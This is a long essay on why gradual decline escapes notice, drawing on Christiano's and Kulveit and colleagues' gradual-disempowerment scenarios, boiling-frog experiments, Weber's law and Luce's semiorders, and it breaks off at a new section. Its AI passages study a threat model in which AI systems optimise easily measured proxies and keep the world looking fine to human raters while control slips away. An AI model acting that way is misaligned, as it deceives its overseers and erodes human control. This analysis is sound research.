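# Why gradual decline can go unnoticed: adaptation, thresholds and shifting standards of judgment

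## What it means for a decline to go unnoticed

A gradual decline is a worsening that comes in steps too small, or too far apart, for any one of them to stand out. Many writers hold that people overlook such losses, whether a sea is losing its fish or a country its civil liberties. Several psychological mechanisms could explain this. People are poor at sensing small differences, adjust their standards to what they have experienced, feel less strongly about a lasting change as time passes, and stop resisting what they believe they cannot alter.

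In writing on artificial intelligence, the idea supports the claim that a society that hands more and more of its decisions to AI systems might lose autonomy, or see its institutions get worse, so slowly that few people object. Autonomy here means people's capacity, individually and together, to make decisions that take effect. Institutional quality means how well courts, legislatures, public agencies and the press do the work people rely on them for.

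### How the AI argument runs

Paul Christiano works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. His *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that machine learning helps most with goals that can be scored quickly, because it tries a huge number of strategies and keeps those that score well. It is therefore more helpful for reducing reported crimes than for reducing crime, and for increasing wealth on paper than for increasing control over resources. In his scenario, people notice and fix the measures that go wrong for a while. Eventually the fixes become too complicated for humans to reason about, and people leave those to trial and error as well. By then human intentions have little influence on where society is going.

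In the decline Christiano describes, many people vaguely sense that something has gone wrong, and populist movements push for poorly directed reforms. Intellectual elites are unsure whether things are going well or badly, because people really are getting richer for a time and the forces at work look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Some states do try to slow the process, but they fall behind economically and militarily. Even so, there may never be a "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

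Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a custom dies out if it ruins the community that practises it. Where AI takes over these roles, institutions no longer need people and lose much of the pressure to treat them well. Elections may continue as before but have less influence on what happens.

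Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humans would notice a decline and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily." Their main reason is more about coordination than perception. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on shaping policy and public opinion, which weakens the institutions that might have protected the workers. Elsewhere they give reasons the decline could be hard to see. Rapid growth could mask a shift in economic power, and people have trouble recognising what being needed does for them because they have never lived in an economy that could do without them.

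Neither account, then, requires a population that is unaware of the decline, although the image of the boiling frog, which the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies to a related scenario, suggests one. Some critics think that even the milder versions assume too much passivity. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight. He cites the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, the later riots against threshing machines, and recent strikes in the creative industries over the use of AI. He also cites reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that someone threatens or takes away.

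Cases like the revolt of the English textile workers are good evidence that people resist a loss they have identified, but weak evidence about how they respond to losses that nobody has yet identified. The textile workers could see what was causing their loss and measure it in wages. Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt, and argue that automated surveillance and security forces could make it ineffective. Still, the claim that few people will object is a prediction about human behaviour, and Jedlička has a point that the scenarios draw only superficially on the sciences that study it.

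### Four points at which a response can fail

A decline can go "unnoticed" in several senses, which the example of a hypothetical small-town daily newspaper that shrinks from forty pages to twelve over ten years helps to distinguish. The United States has many real examples. The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports that about 5,400 American newspapers survive, down from nearly 9,000 in 2004, and describes a regional paper in southern Illinois with three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. According to Rebuild Local News' *Local Journalist Index* (2026), the country had about 40 local journalists per 100,000 residents in 2002 and now has 7.8, an average loss of just under 7% a year. At that rate, a newsroom of fifteen would lose about one reporter a year.

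A subscriber to the shrinking paper may not detect the change at all. Today's edition looks like yesterday's, and the edition from ten years ago is in an archive, if it survives. Much of the lost coverage also leaves no visible gap. When no reporter attends the planning committee, readers see no blank space where the story would have been. Many people also barely follow local news. Pew Research Center's *Local News Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that the share of American adults who follow it very closely fell from 37% in 2016 to 21% in December 2025.

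Another subscriber knows that the paper once had forty pages and still calls it decent, because twelve pages is what local papers have these days. This subscriber has noticed the change, but now judges the paper by a lower standard. A reference point is the level against which a person judges a present state as better or worse. Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk, holds that people value outcomes as gains or losses from such a point rather than as total amounts. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) restates the theory's best-known claim, loss aversion, which is that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. If the subscriber's reference point falls along with the page count, the subscriber doesn't perceive a loss, so loss aversion has no effect. A proposal to hire back two reporters would then look like a gain rather than a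 partial recovery of a loss, and so would count for less than it should.

A subscriber can also keep the old standard and lose the feeling. If asked, this subscriber will correctly say that the paper has become much worse, but the irritation they felt when the court reports vanished has worn off. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, in which the feelings caused by a lasting change in circumstances weaken over time. It differs from a changed standard because the person's judgment stays the same, although judgment and feeling are hard to separate in practice, especially with a single survey question.

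Finally, a subscriber may see the decline, condemn it, care about it and still do nothing. One subscription will not pay for a reporter, and cancelling in protest makes matters worse. Some people in this position have resigned themselves, meaning they no longer resist a loss they still recognise and dislike. Others would act if they thought their neighbours would. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of coordination problem, which could stop a population from acting even if everyone saw the decline clearly.

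The remedies differ accordingly. A published count of reporters per resident helps a town that has not detected the loss. Bound volumes of the old paper, or an elderly neighbour with a good memory, may help a town whose standard has slipped. Neither does much for subscribers who already know about the decline and mind it. The four points also do not always come in order. In Christiano's essay, people sense that something is wrong before they can say what, and they direct their anger at the wrong target.

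Surveys about local news show how hard it is to tell from the outside which failure has occurred. Pew Research Center (2024) judged that many Americans seem unaware of the financial trouble of local news, since 63% thought their local outlets were doing very or somewhat well financially. This looks like a failure of detection, but the share had fallen from 71% in 2018 and fell further to 57% by August 2025, so people were noticing, though late and only in part. The question was also about the finances of local outlets in general, and a reader can know a lot about a newspaper's quality without knowing anything about its finances.

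Other survey answers are even more ambiguous. In Pew Research Center's data, the share of adults who call local outlets extremely or very important to their community dropped from 44% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. People may have come to expect less or stopped caring, or they may have correctly judged that thinner outlets matter less. They may also have found substitutes, since 42% now get local news at least sometimes from sources that publish only online, up from 15% in 2018. Among adults who do not pay for local news, about one in ten gave poor quality as the main reason in 2018, 2024 and 2025, while newspapers kept closing. That steady share doesn't show whether people's standards fell along with the quality of the news, because the question allowed only one main reason and half of the non-payers chose the plentiful supply of free news.

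### Change within one memory and across generations

Shifting baseline syndrome is the tendency of each generation to treat the conditions it first encountered as normal and to measure later change against them. Edge's *Shifting Baseline Syndrome* recounts that the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly coined the term in 1995.

Adaptation changes a person's standard, but a community's standard can also fall because its members are replaced. A sixty-year-old who comes to see a twelve-page newspaper as normal has adapted, while a twenty-year-old who sees it that way never had another standard. A town's idea of a good newspaper can therefore fall simply because residents are born, die and move away, even if each of them has a perfect memory and never changes their standard. Evidence that individuals adapt does not show that standards are lost between generations, nor does a gap between age groups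 show that anyone adapted.

Whether the generational mechanism or the faster ones matter more for AI depends on how quickly the loss would come. *What failure looks like* (2019) makes it sound more gradual than Christiano does in his replies to comments, where he concedes that the slow phase could seem pretty brief to an onlooker and gives an example that lasts two years. That would be too short for one generation to replace another. Nearly every adult would remember what life was like before, and only mechanisms that work within months could keep people from objecting. If the loss took forty years instead, half the workforce might never have known a public office or a company that people ran without AI advisers, and the generational mechanism could produce most of the effect by itself.

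### Why autonomy is harder to judge than a light or a price

Laboratory research on small changes mostly uses things that people can see or count. Autonomy and institutional quality differ from these in two ways that could matter a great deal. First, people cannot perceive them directly. A person can see a lamp grow dim, but has to infer that a court has become less independent, usually from what other people say about it. Second, they have no agreed unit of measurement. Two shoppers who disagree about whether bread is expensive can still agree on its price, but two citizens who disagree about whether parliament has grown weaker have no comparable figure to check.

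People also rarely get feedback on some kinds of decline. Shoppers see the price of bread every week, but most people find out whether the courts will protect them only when they need protection. Similarly, someone who always follows an AI system's advice finds out how free they still are to refuse it only when they want to.

Kulveit and colleagues write that society lacks external reference points for measuring how well many of these systems still serve human interests. As substitutes, they suggest tracking AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. These figures would be useful, but they run into Christiano's problem, because a number that everyone watches becomes a target. A police force that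 aims to reduce complaints can do so by suppressing them, and Christiano counts appearing prosperous among the easily measured goals that the whole system pursues. In one of the replies, he imagines that videos of the world would still look fine to human raters after control had already been lost. Those people would stay silent because the evidence in front of them was misleading, which psychological research on how people perceive small differences would not explain.

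Abstract goods might, however, be easier to defend than the comparison with dim lights implies, at least while the people whose job is to raise the alarm remain in their posts. Institutions often decline through events that have dates, such as a new law or the dismissal of a judge, and opposition parties and journalists have every reason to publicize them. No one has a similar reason to point out that a lamp is slowly being turned down.

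For these reasons, a researcher's method matters a good deal. An experimenter who dims a lamp knows exactly how much light has gone and can say with confidence that a participant missed the change. Surveys that follow people through a serious illness or the loss of a job deal with far weightier changes, but researchers have only the respondents' ratings. A rating that returns to its old level may mean that the feeling has recovered or that the respondent now uses the scale differently. Market records show what people did with their own money, in a setting where prices give quick and frequent feedback. Opinion research can ask about courts and elections directly, but it has no comparable objective measure of how much they have changed. Researchers often compare public opinion with expert ratings instead, but experts also judge against reference points. Studies of people using AI come closest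 in subject.

A finding about unnoticed decline applies more widely when its cause is not specific to the thing studied. If people miss a dimming light because of how the eye works, the finding has no bearing on whether they would miss the decline of a parliament. If they miss it because they compare the present with the recent past and rarely with anything older, they could well miss a parliament's decline too, since that habit does not depend on eyesight. Researchers would still need to show this with parliaments, or with something much more like them than a light.

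## Animal experiments: the boiling frog

The best-known evidence that gradual change escapes notice is a story about a frog that jumps out of boiling water but, if placed in cool water and heated slowly, stays there until it cooks. German physiologists did heat frogs slowly around 1870, and some of the frogs sat still until they died. But the physiologists were studying nerves and reflexes, and those frogs died long before the water could boil.

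### What the physiologists did

In 1869, Friedrich Goltz was looking for the seat of the soul. His fellow physiologist Eduard Pflüger believed that the spinal cord had a consciousness separate from the brain's, so Goltz removed the brains of some frogs and compared how they and intact frogs reacted to gradually heated water. Today I Found Out's *Will a Frog Actually Allow Itself to be Boiled Alive* quotes the philosopher George Lewes's description of the results. The brainless frogs sat quietly until they died at about 40 °C. The intact frogs grew uneasy at 25 °C, struggled harder to escape as the water warmed, and died at 42 °C without getting out.

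Three years later Heinzmann, a medical student in Jena, took up a narrower problem. Physiologists already knew that a motor nerve, the kind that makes a muscle contract, produces no twitch if heat, pressure or electric current builds up slowly enough, even when the build-up destroys the nerve. In *Ueber die Wirkung sehr allmäliger Aenderungen thermischer Reize auf die Empfindungsnerven*, Heinzmann (1872) asked whether sensory nerves behave the same way, and whether an animal could die of heat without making a single defensive movement. Carl Fratscher continued this work in 1875 and heated his frogs even more slowly.

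| Experiment | Frog | Water temperature | °C per minute | What the frog did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goltz | Intact | 17.5 to 56 °C in about 10 min | 3.8 | Uneasy at 25 °C, struggled, died at 42 °C |
| Heinzmann, no. 5 | Cerebral hemispheres destroyed | From 20 °C | 0.4 | Tried to escape at 32 °C |
| Heinzmann, no. 12 | Intact, free to jump | 23 to 39 °C in 95 min | 0.17 | Sat still until rigid |
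| Heinzmann, no. 14 | Intact, free to jump | 21 to 37.8 °C in 86 min | 0.20 | Sat still until rigid |
| Fratscher, no. 36 | Intact | 20 to 38 °C in 136 min | 0.13 | Stayed, stopped breathing |
| Fratscher, no. 37 | Intact | 20.3 to 36.5 °C in 139 min | 0.12 | Stayed, stopped breathing |
| Fratscher, no. 38 | Intact | 21 to 25 °C in 31 min, then 26 to 29 °C in 5 min | 0.13, then 0.6 | Very agitated in the second phase, tried to escape |

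In 1888 the American biologist William Thompson Sedgwick attributed the disagreement to the speed of heating, since Goltz had heated his frogs about twenty times as fast as Heinzmann had. He concluded that even a normal frog makes no reflex movement if the heating is gradual enough. But according to Today I Found Out, Sedgwick admitted that several contemporaries had watched frogs try to leave 25-degree water however slowly it was heated.

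Edward Scripture's textbook *The New Psychology* (1897) later added the claim that "a live frog can actually be boiled without a movement", citing an experiment in which the water was heated at 0.002 °C per second for two and a half hours. Heating at that rate for that long warms the water by only 18 degrees. Fratscher's frog died at about 38 °C, and boiling it would have taken nearly eight more hours.

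The most important of the motionless frogs had intact brains and could have escaped. People who debunk the legend sometimes reply that the frogs had no brains or could not get away, which is true of many of the others. Heinzmann began with frogs whose cerebral hemispheres he had destroyed, then hung two intact frogs by a hook through the jaw. Both became restless and spoiled the experiment. He slung the next one painlessly under its forelegs, and it stayed still, but he worried that hanging had tired it out. So he built a glass basin with moss on the bottom and a cardboard screen around it, and the frog in his twelfth experiment sat there for 95 minutes with nothing to stop it from jumping away.

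A better objection is that Heinzmann treated the frogs' movements as disturbances and gave no totals for the voluntary ones. He writes that very many of the trials with intact frogs failed, because a falling object or a slammed door was often enough to make the animal move, and he describes only a selection of his experiments. In one of a parallel series with cooling water, a frog tried to flee at −4 °C on legs that had already frozen. Heinzmann could find no noise, vibration or sudden cooling to explain the attempt, so he attributed it to the voluntary movements that so often ruined his work with intact frogs. His approach was defensible for his own purpose, because a few clean cases are enough to show that sensory nerves can fail to respond to slow heating. Finding out what a frog usually does, however, would require counting the voluntary movements.

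A motionless frog may still feel the heat. After five minutes in water at 37 °C, Heinzmann's frogs did not react to a pinch, a flame, acetic acid or an electric shock, and they needed 20 to 25 minutes to recover. A frog at that temperature stays put whatever it senses. This loss of function probably explains why frogs stayed still during the last few degrees of the slow experiments, but not why they stayed still in the upper twenties. At those temperatures, the speed of heating seems to have mattered. In Fratscher's experiment 38, the frog tried to escape after he enlarged the flame, although the water was still below 30 °C.

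### What modern biologists measure

Modern biologists mostly call the story false. Douglas Melton of Harvard said in 1995 that a frog in cold water will jump before the water gets hot, because frogs "don't sit still for you". George Zug, then curator of reptiles and amphibians at the National Museum of Natural History in Washington, said that a frog would certainly get out if it could. In 2002 Victor Hutchison, a retired University of Oklahoma zoologist who had spent much of his career studying how amphibians cope with heat, called the legend "entirely incorrect". In the experiments he described, the water warms by about 1.1 °C a minute, and the frog becomes more and more active and eventually jumps out if it can.

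Heinzmann would have expected the same, because all of his trials failed when the water warmed by more than 0.3 °C a minute, and Hutchison's figure is more than three times that. The two men therefore do not contradict each other if only the speed of warming is considered.

Hutchison's figure comes from the standard test of heat tolerance, which measures the critical thermal maximum, the temperature at which an animal's movements become too disorganised for it to escape conditions that will soon kill it. A researcher lets the animal settle at a starting temperature, warms it at a steady rate, often between 0.5 and 1.5 °C a minute, and notes the temperature at which it fails. *The critical thermal maximum* (Lutterschmidt and Hutchison, 1997) reviewed 725 papers published since two herpetologists introduced the method in 1944. Researchers still disagree about what counts as failure. In a companion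 paper based on 610 fish, amphibians and reptiles, Lutterschmidt and Hutchison argued for the onset of spasms, but *Finding the right thermal limit* reports that researchers also use loss of coordination, coma and death.

The result also depends on where the test starts and how fast it runs. Kingsolver and Umbanhowar (2018), in *The analysis and interpretation of critical temperatures*, explain this with a simple model. Suppose that the rate at which animals collapse depends only on the current temperature *T* and grows exponentially with it, as *a*·e^(*bT*). If the test starts at *T*₀ and warms the animal by *r* degrees a minute, the probability that it is still functioning at temperature *T* is

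exp[ −(*a* / *br*) · (e^(*bT*) − e^(*bT*₀)) ]

Faster heating (a larger *r*) or a warmer start brings the exponent closer to zero. Fewer animals have then collapsed by any given temperature, and the average temperature of collapse is higher, because the animals reach each temperature in less time. Suppose an animal has a 1% chance of collapsing in each minute it spends between 38 and 39 °C. At 1 °C a minute, it passes through that range in one minute, so its risk is 1%. At 0.1 °C a minute, it takes ten minutes, and the risk is nearly 10%. A warmer start removes the time the animal would have spent at lower temperatures.

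In experiments on tsetse flies that Kingsolver and Umbanhowar reanalysed, changing the starting temperature and heating rate shifted the flies' average critical temperatures by 6 to 8 °C or more. The best version of their model accounted for 58% of the variation in the flies' upper limit. Some of the remaining variation may reflect what the flies experienced during the test, since a slow test allows time for stress to build up and for the flies to acclimatise.

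All this concerns the point at which a body fails, while the legend is about whether a frog leaves before then. *Electrophysiological Investigation of Different Methods of Anesthesia in Lobster and Crayfish* describes an experiment, prompted by the legend, in which three lobsters and seven crayfish were implanted with electrodes and warmed from 7 to 40 °C at about 1 °C a minute. The animals died without any apparent stress or movement. Above 32 °C, touching them no longer produced a nervous response distinguishable from the background. Heat can evidently disable an animal without first provoking it to flee, even at a rate of warming that makes frogs jump.

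Biologists use a separate measure, the voluntary thermal maximum, for an animal's willingness to leave. *Does behavioral thermal tolerance predict distribution pattern and habitat use* describes the procedure for two South American frog species. Each frog sat in a heated metal box with a lid light enough to push aside, and a fine probe in its groin recorded its temperature when it left.

Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho (2020), in *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits*, came closest to a modern test of the legend. They warmed bullfrogs in a dry container at 0.17 to 0.87 °C a minute. All 15 normally hydrated frogs left, at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C, and the heating rate did not affect the temperature at which they left. The slowest rate matches that of Heinzmann's twelfth experiment, which makes this much stronger evidence against the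 legend than Hutchison's remark. However, eight of 15 severely dehydrated frogs stayed and died.

The bullfrog study leaves two gaps. Fratscher heated his frogs more slowly than the study did, and he heated them in water, which warms an animal more evenly than the floor of a box. Very slow heating could also be a special case. *Heat-Induced Hatching* points out that faster warming raised the same bullfrogs' critical thermal maximum, the temperature at which they collapse, but did not change the temperature at which they chose to leave. Slower warming should therefore bring the collapse temperature down towards the exit temperature, and at some speed the two might meet. A frog warmed at that speed would be unable to jump by the time it wanted to. This is speculation, but it would explain some of the old results without assuming that the frog was lulled.

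On the other side, slow warming is nothing exotic for a frog. *Swimming with Predators and Pesticides* gives 0.05 °C a minute as a natural rate for ponds, slower than any of the heating in Jena. Frogs regulate their temperature by moving, and one that never responded to warming at this pace would be in trouble on any hot afternoon. (The tadpoles in that study had no way out, since the researchers warmed them until they stopped moving.)

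The first half of the legend is false because a frog that lands in boiling water dies, as Melton said, instead of jumping out. The second half is false for a healthy frog in a pan on a stove. Even at Heinzmann's limit of 0.3 °C a minute, a pan of water at room temperature would take about four and a half hours to boil. The old experiments do support a finding about reflexes under extremely slow heating. Frogs with damaged brains regularly failed to move before the heat disabled them, and so did some intact frogs in very quiet surroundings.

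### The frog in argument

Political uses of the boiling frog story include very little of this detail. In 1960 Walter Trohan used it in the *Chicago Tribune* against Americans who wanted to ease Cold War tensions. Twenty years later, survivalists used it to explain why they were stockpiling food for the collapse of civilisation. Al Gore applied it to the environment in a *New York Times* article in 1989 and to global warming in the film *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), in which someone rescues the frog. Libertarians use it to describe the slow erosion of civil liberties. In business it can serve as advice to introduce changes gradually so that people will accept them. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's application of it to a society sliding towards an AI catastrophe is one of the latest uses.

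The journalist James Fallows began campaigning against the boiling frog story in 2006 because it is inaccurate. Legal Planet's *Frogs, Boiling Water, and Climate Change* supported his call to retire "this stupid canard". It was a reply to a colleague who had wondered whether humans were smarter than frogs about the climate, and it argued that humans are clearly dumber, since frogs do jump out. In 2009, the economist Paul Krugman used the image in a column but pointed out that real frogs behave differently. Fallows then declared the story acceptable as long as the writer says that it is not literally true.

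The law professor Eugene Volokh had already defended the boiling frog metaphor on similar grounds in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He argued that a metaphor can be useful whatever the animal does, and compared the frog to the ostrich with its head in the sand, an image people understand regardless of how ostriches behave.

The comparison holds only for some uses of the frog. Calling someone an ostrich means that they ignore bad news, a habit everybody already knows people have, so the accusation doesn't depend on how birds behave. But speakers often use the frog as evidence about people. In a 1990 lecture on climate change, the British diplomat Crispin Tickell said that the experiment "has lessons for another animal—ourselves", and that people are hardly aware of drastic change if it takes a few generations. That may well be true, but a frog's behaviour could not show it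 even if the legend were accurate. Since real frogs jump out, the story provides no evidence, and the speaker is left with the unproven claim that humans overlook slow change.

The story also takes for granted that the water is getting hotter, whereas in politics people disagree about whether a danger is growing. Trohan and Gore applied the same fable to very different dangers, and their audiences could not have learned from it whether either danger was real. And a frog can leave by itself, but people who want to stop a government from weakening the courts have to act together.

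Finding out whether people miss gradual changes requires tests on people, and Heinzmann described a few at the end of his report. He put two fingers into a glass of mercury while his professor, Wilhelm Preyer, warmed or cooled it from behind a screen. Over seven minutes the temperature rose from 35.8 to 37.1 °C, and Heinzmann felt nothing until it jumped to 38.3 °C. On another occasion the mercury cooled by 4 °C in 15 minutes without anyone noticing, and a few observers thought it was cooling when it was warming. These were casual trials at harmless temperatures, but they show people missing a slow change that a thermometer easily detects. The cause may simply lie in the skin's temperature sense.

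Economists have since studied gradual change in a setting closer to a social one. *How to subsidize contributions to public goods* (Offerman and van der Veen, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants decided how much to contribute to a public good, which benefits everyone in a group whether or not they pay towards it. The experimenters subsidised contributions and raised the subsidy either gradually or quickly. Raising it to an intermediate level had a modest effect at either speed. Raising it to a substantial level had a strong effect when done quickly, but only a modest one when done gradually. So people can respond less to a large change when it arrives slowly, even if the change is in their favour. But participants could presumably see the subsidy rise, since it was a plain number. They may have noticed every increase and kept contributing what they were used to, in which case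 the result would reflect habit rather than a failure of perception.

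## Perception experiments: noticeable differences and slow visual change

There are two possible reasons why Heinzmann did not feel the mercury warming around his fingers. The temperature difference may have been too small to feel, even if he had moved his fingers straight from a cooler glass to a warmer one. Or it may have been large enough to feel, and he missed it only because the change was so slow. Psychologists have studied small differences since the 1830s, but most of their experiments on slow changes in full view date from 2000 or later.

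### The smallest difference a person can notice

To find out how small a difference in brightness someone can see, a researcher repeatedly shows them two lamps and asks which is brighter. One lamp stays at a fixed brightness and the other varies. When the two are equal, the person can only guess, and picks the varying lamp half the time. As the gap widens, the share of correct answers rises smoothly towards 100%, with no point at which the difference suddenly becomes visible. The researcher therefore has to choose a success rate by convention, commonly 75%, which is halfway between guessing and certainty. The gap that produces this rate is the just-noticeable difference. *Weighted utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the market* similarly defines it as the smallest increase that a person notices with a certain threshold probability.

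A difference below this threshold can therefore still affect people's judgments. Someone whose just-noticeable difference is 8 units will pick the brighter of two lamps more than half the time when the gap is 4 units, though they may feel that they are guessing.

Ernst Heinrich Weber proposed in 1834 that the just-noticeable difference grows in proportion to the starting magnitude:

Δ*I* / *I* = *k*

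Here *I* is the starting intensity, Δ*I* is the just-noticeable difference and *k* is a constant called the Weber fraction. For lifted weights, *k* is roughly 0.02. A person who can just tell 100 grams from 102 can therefore just tell 1,000 grams from about 1,020.

Gustav Fechner went a step further in 1860. He wanted to measure sensation itself, and assumed that every just-noticeable difference adds the same amount to it. A small increase in sensation is then d*S* = *c* · d*I* / *I*, and adding up these increases from the faintest detectable intensity *I*₀ gives

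*S* = *c* · ln(*I* / *I*₀)

On this view, multiplying the intensity by a fixed factor always adds the same amount of sensation. If the Weber fraction is 0.1, going from 10 to 20 units takes just over seven noticeable steps, and so does going from 100 to 200.

Weber's law holds well in the middle of most sensory ranges but fails at the extremes. For very faint lights and sounds, the fraction rises steeply because random activity in the senses masks small differences. For pure tones, it shrinks slowly as they get louder. Fechner's assumption that all noticeable steps feel equally large has held up less well. In the 1950s, S. S. Stevens asked people to put numbers on how strong a stimulus felt, and their answers followed powers of the intensity instead of its logarithm. Doubling the intensity of a light made it seem only about a quarter brighter, while doubling an electric current through the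 fingers made it feel around ten times as strong. The number of noticeable steps in a change therefore does not show how large the change will feel.

### Not noticing and not saying so

A cautious person asked whether anything has changed can say no, whereas someone asked which of two lamps is brighter has to choose one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar research in the 1950s, separates what people can tell apart from how readily they report it. It assumes that each look at a scene leaves an impression whose strength varies at random but is greater on average when something has changed. The person reports a change whenever that strength exceeds a level called the criterion.

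To estimate both quantities, a researcher must include trials in which nothing changes. If *H* is the share of real changes that a person reports and *F* is the share of unchanged trials on which they wrongly report one, then

sensitivity: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose two people each watch 100 films with a change and 100 without. Anna reports a change in 69 of the changing films and 31 of the others, and Ben in 31 and 7. Ben misses more than twice as many changes as Anna, but they are equally sensitive, with a *d*′ of about 1. Ben simply wants more evidence before he speaks.

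Many things can raise a person's criterion, such as the embarrassment of a false alarm or, as studies of visual search suggest, the rarity of what they are looking for. A citizen who tells a pollster that the courts are working normally may have seen no sign of trouble, or may have seen one and judged it too weak to mention. Researchers cannot distinguish these two cases if they ask only about courts that have actually declined.

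### Dots, numerals and lives

Weber's law also applies to number when people have no time to count. In a typical experiment, blue and yellow dots flash up briefly and the participant says which colour has more. Accuracy depends on the ratio, so comparing 10 dots with 12 is about as hard as comparing 50 with 60. In 2008 the psychologists Justin Halberda and Lisa Feigenson estimated a Weber fraction of about 0.11 for adults and 0.53 for three-year-olds. The law does not hold for groups of up to about four dots, which adults recognise at a glance with almost no errors.

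Written numerals remove most of this limit. An adult who would do little better than guess when comparing 99 dots with 100 can easily tell which numeral is larger. With numerals, closeness affects only people's speed. Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer reported in 1967 that people take slightly longer to say which of two digits is larger when the digits are close together, like 8 and 9. Because numerals are easy to compare, a published count of reporters can reveal a loss that no reader would otherwise notice.

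People can read a difference correctly and still not give it full weight. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were. The researchers called this psychophysical numbing, because a given number of lives seemed to count for less against a larger total, much as a given amount of light is less noticeable against a brighter background.

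The results only partly resemble Weber's law. Respondents who cared only about the proportion saved would have asked for 174,000 lives in the larger group, and those who cared only about the number of lives would have asked for 9,000 both times. The medians fall in between. Respondents also had the figures in front of them, so the results don't reflect a failure of perception. Some may have been judging how impressive the institute was, and the share of a problem it solves is a sensible measure of that. The study suggests that proportional thinking can extend well beyond sensory perception, but its cause may be quite different from the one that limits sight and touch.

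### A chain of steps that nobody can tell apart

Suppose a man prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. A researcher sets out 401 cups. The first contains one cube, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five. The man cannot taste any difference between neighbouring cups and has no preference between them, but he clearly prefers the first cup to the last. This example comes from Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956), and Suzuki restates it in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (2010). Luce used it to challenge the standard economic assumption that a person who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must be indifferent between A and C.

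In place of that assumption, Luce proposed a structure called a semiorder. Each option *x* has a value *u*(*x*), and a person prefers *x* to *y* only if the difference in value exceeds a fixed threshold δ:

*x* ≻ *y* if and only if *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) + δ

Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved that, for any finite set of options, such values exist exactly when the preferences meet three conditions, which Suzuki sets out:

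- Nobody prefers an option to itself.
- If *w* ≻ *x* and *y* ≻ *z*, then *w* ≻ *z* or *y* ≻ *x*.
- If *w* ≻ *x* and *x* ≻ *y*, then for any other option *z*, either *w* ≻ *z* or *z* ≻ *y*.

The last condition holds because two noticeable steps put *w* more than 2δ above *y*, and nothing can lie within δ of both.

Whether the man notices the change therefore depends on which cups he compares. Suppose he can taste only differences of more than half a cube. If he compares each cup with the one before, he will reach five cubes without ever noticing a change. If he keeps the first cup beside him and sips from it each time, he will notice after 51 steps. Similarly, a newspaper subscriber who compares each edition with the previous day's can miss a gradual decline that they might notice by comparing today's edition with one from ten years ago. The same argument applies to any judgment that has a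 threshold, as long as each step is smaller than that threshold.

The threshold is a simplification, though. As Suzuki explains, Luce wanted a non-statistical version of the just-noticeable difference, whereas real detection improves smoothly with the size of the gap. A drinker who compared neighbouring cups enough times would do very slightly better than chance. For the same reason, a survey of many thousands of people could in principle pick up a shift that none of them is sure about, if their errors are independent and do not all lean the same way.

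Economists had noticed what the problem implied for welfare before Luce gave it a formal structure. Armstrong (1951), in *Utility and the theory of welfare*, argued that indifference cannot mean equal welfare, because a person may be indifferent at every step of a series and still clearly prefer one end to the other. Similarly, a public agency could hand over one small decision after another to an AI system without anyone objecting to any of them, even if people would mind the overall result very much.

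### Noticeable differences without a unit

A just-noticeable difference in brightness can be expressed in units of light, but judicial independence has no such unit, so it is not obvious what the smallest noticeable loss of it would be. Luce and Suppes write in *Representational Measurement Theory* that numerical measurement seems possible where people have a clear sense of "greater than". A researcher could describe forty court systems, present them in pairs and ask lawyers which of the two is more independent, allowing "I can't tell" as an answer. If the answers met the conditions for a semiorder, the researcher could assign each court system a value, using the smallest noticeable difference as the unit. One system might then be at least three noticeable steps above another.

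Weber's law would still not apply to such a scale, because the law requires a true zero. Suppose an index of judicial independence falls from 80 to 76, a loss of 5%. If its designers had added 20 points to every score, the same fall would run from 100 to 96, a loss of 4%. The court has changed by the same amount in both cases, but the Weber fraction differs because the index's zero point is arbitrary.

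The answers might also fail to form a scale. A court can become faster and better funded while its judges lose their security of tenure. Lawyers who compare courts in pairs may attend to different features in each pair, and so rank A above B, B above C and C above A. The researcher also can't mark the answers right or wrong, as they could with lamps. Someone who sees no difference between two courts may have missed one, or may hold a defensible view of independence under which the courts are equal.

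So it makes little sense to use experiments on lamps to predict what percentage of their autonomy people could lose without noticing. Luce's chain of steps applies more easily, because it requires only that some differences are too small for people to tell apart. Researchers can also count some of what happens in institutions, such as how many judges a government dismisses or how often officials override an AI recommendation, and could measure how large a change in those figures people notice. They would then have to argue that the figures reflect what matters.

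### Slow changes in full view

Luce's coffee drinker doesn't notice the change because each step is too small to detect. In another group of experiments, people miss changes that are easily large enough to see.

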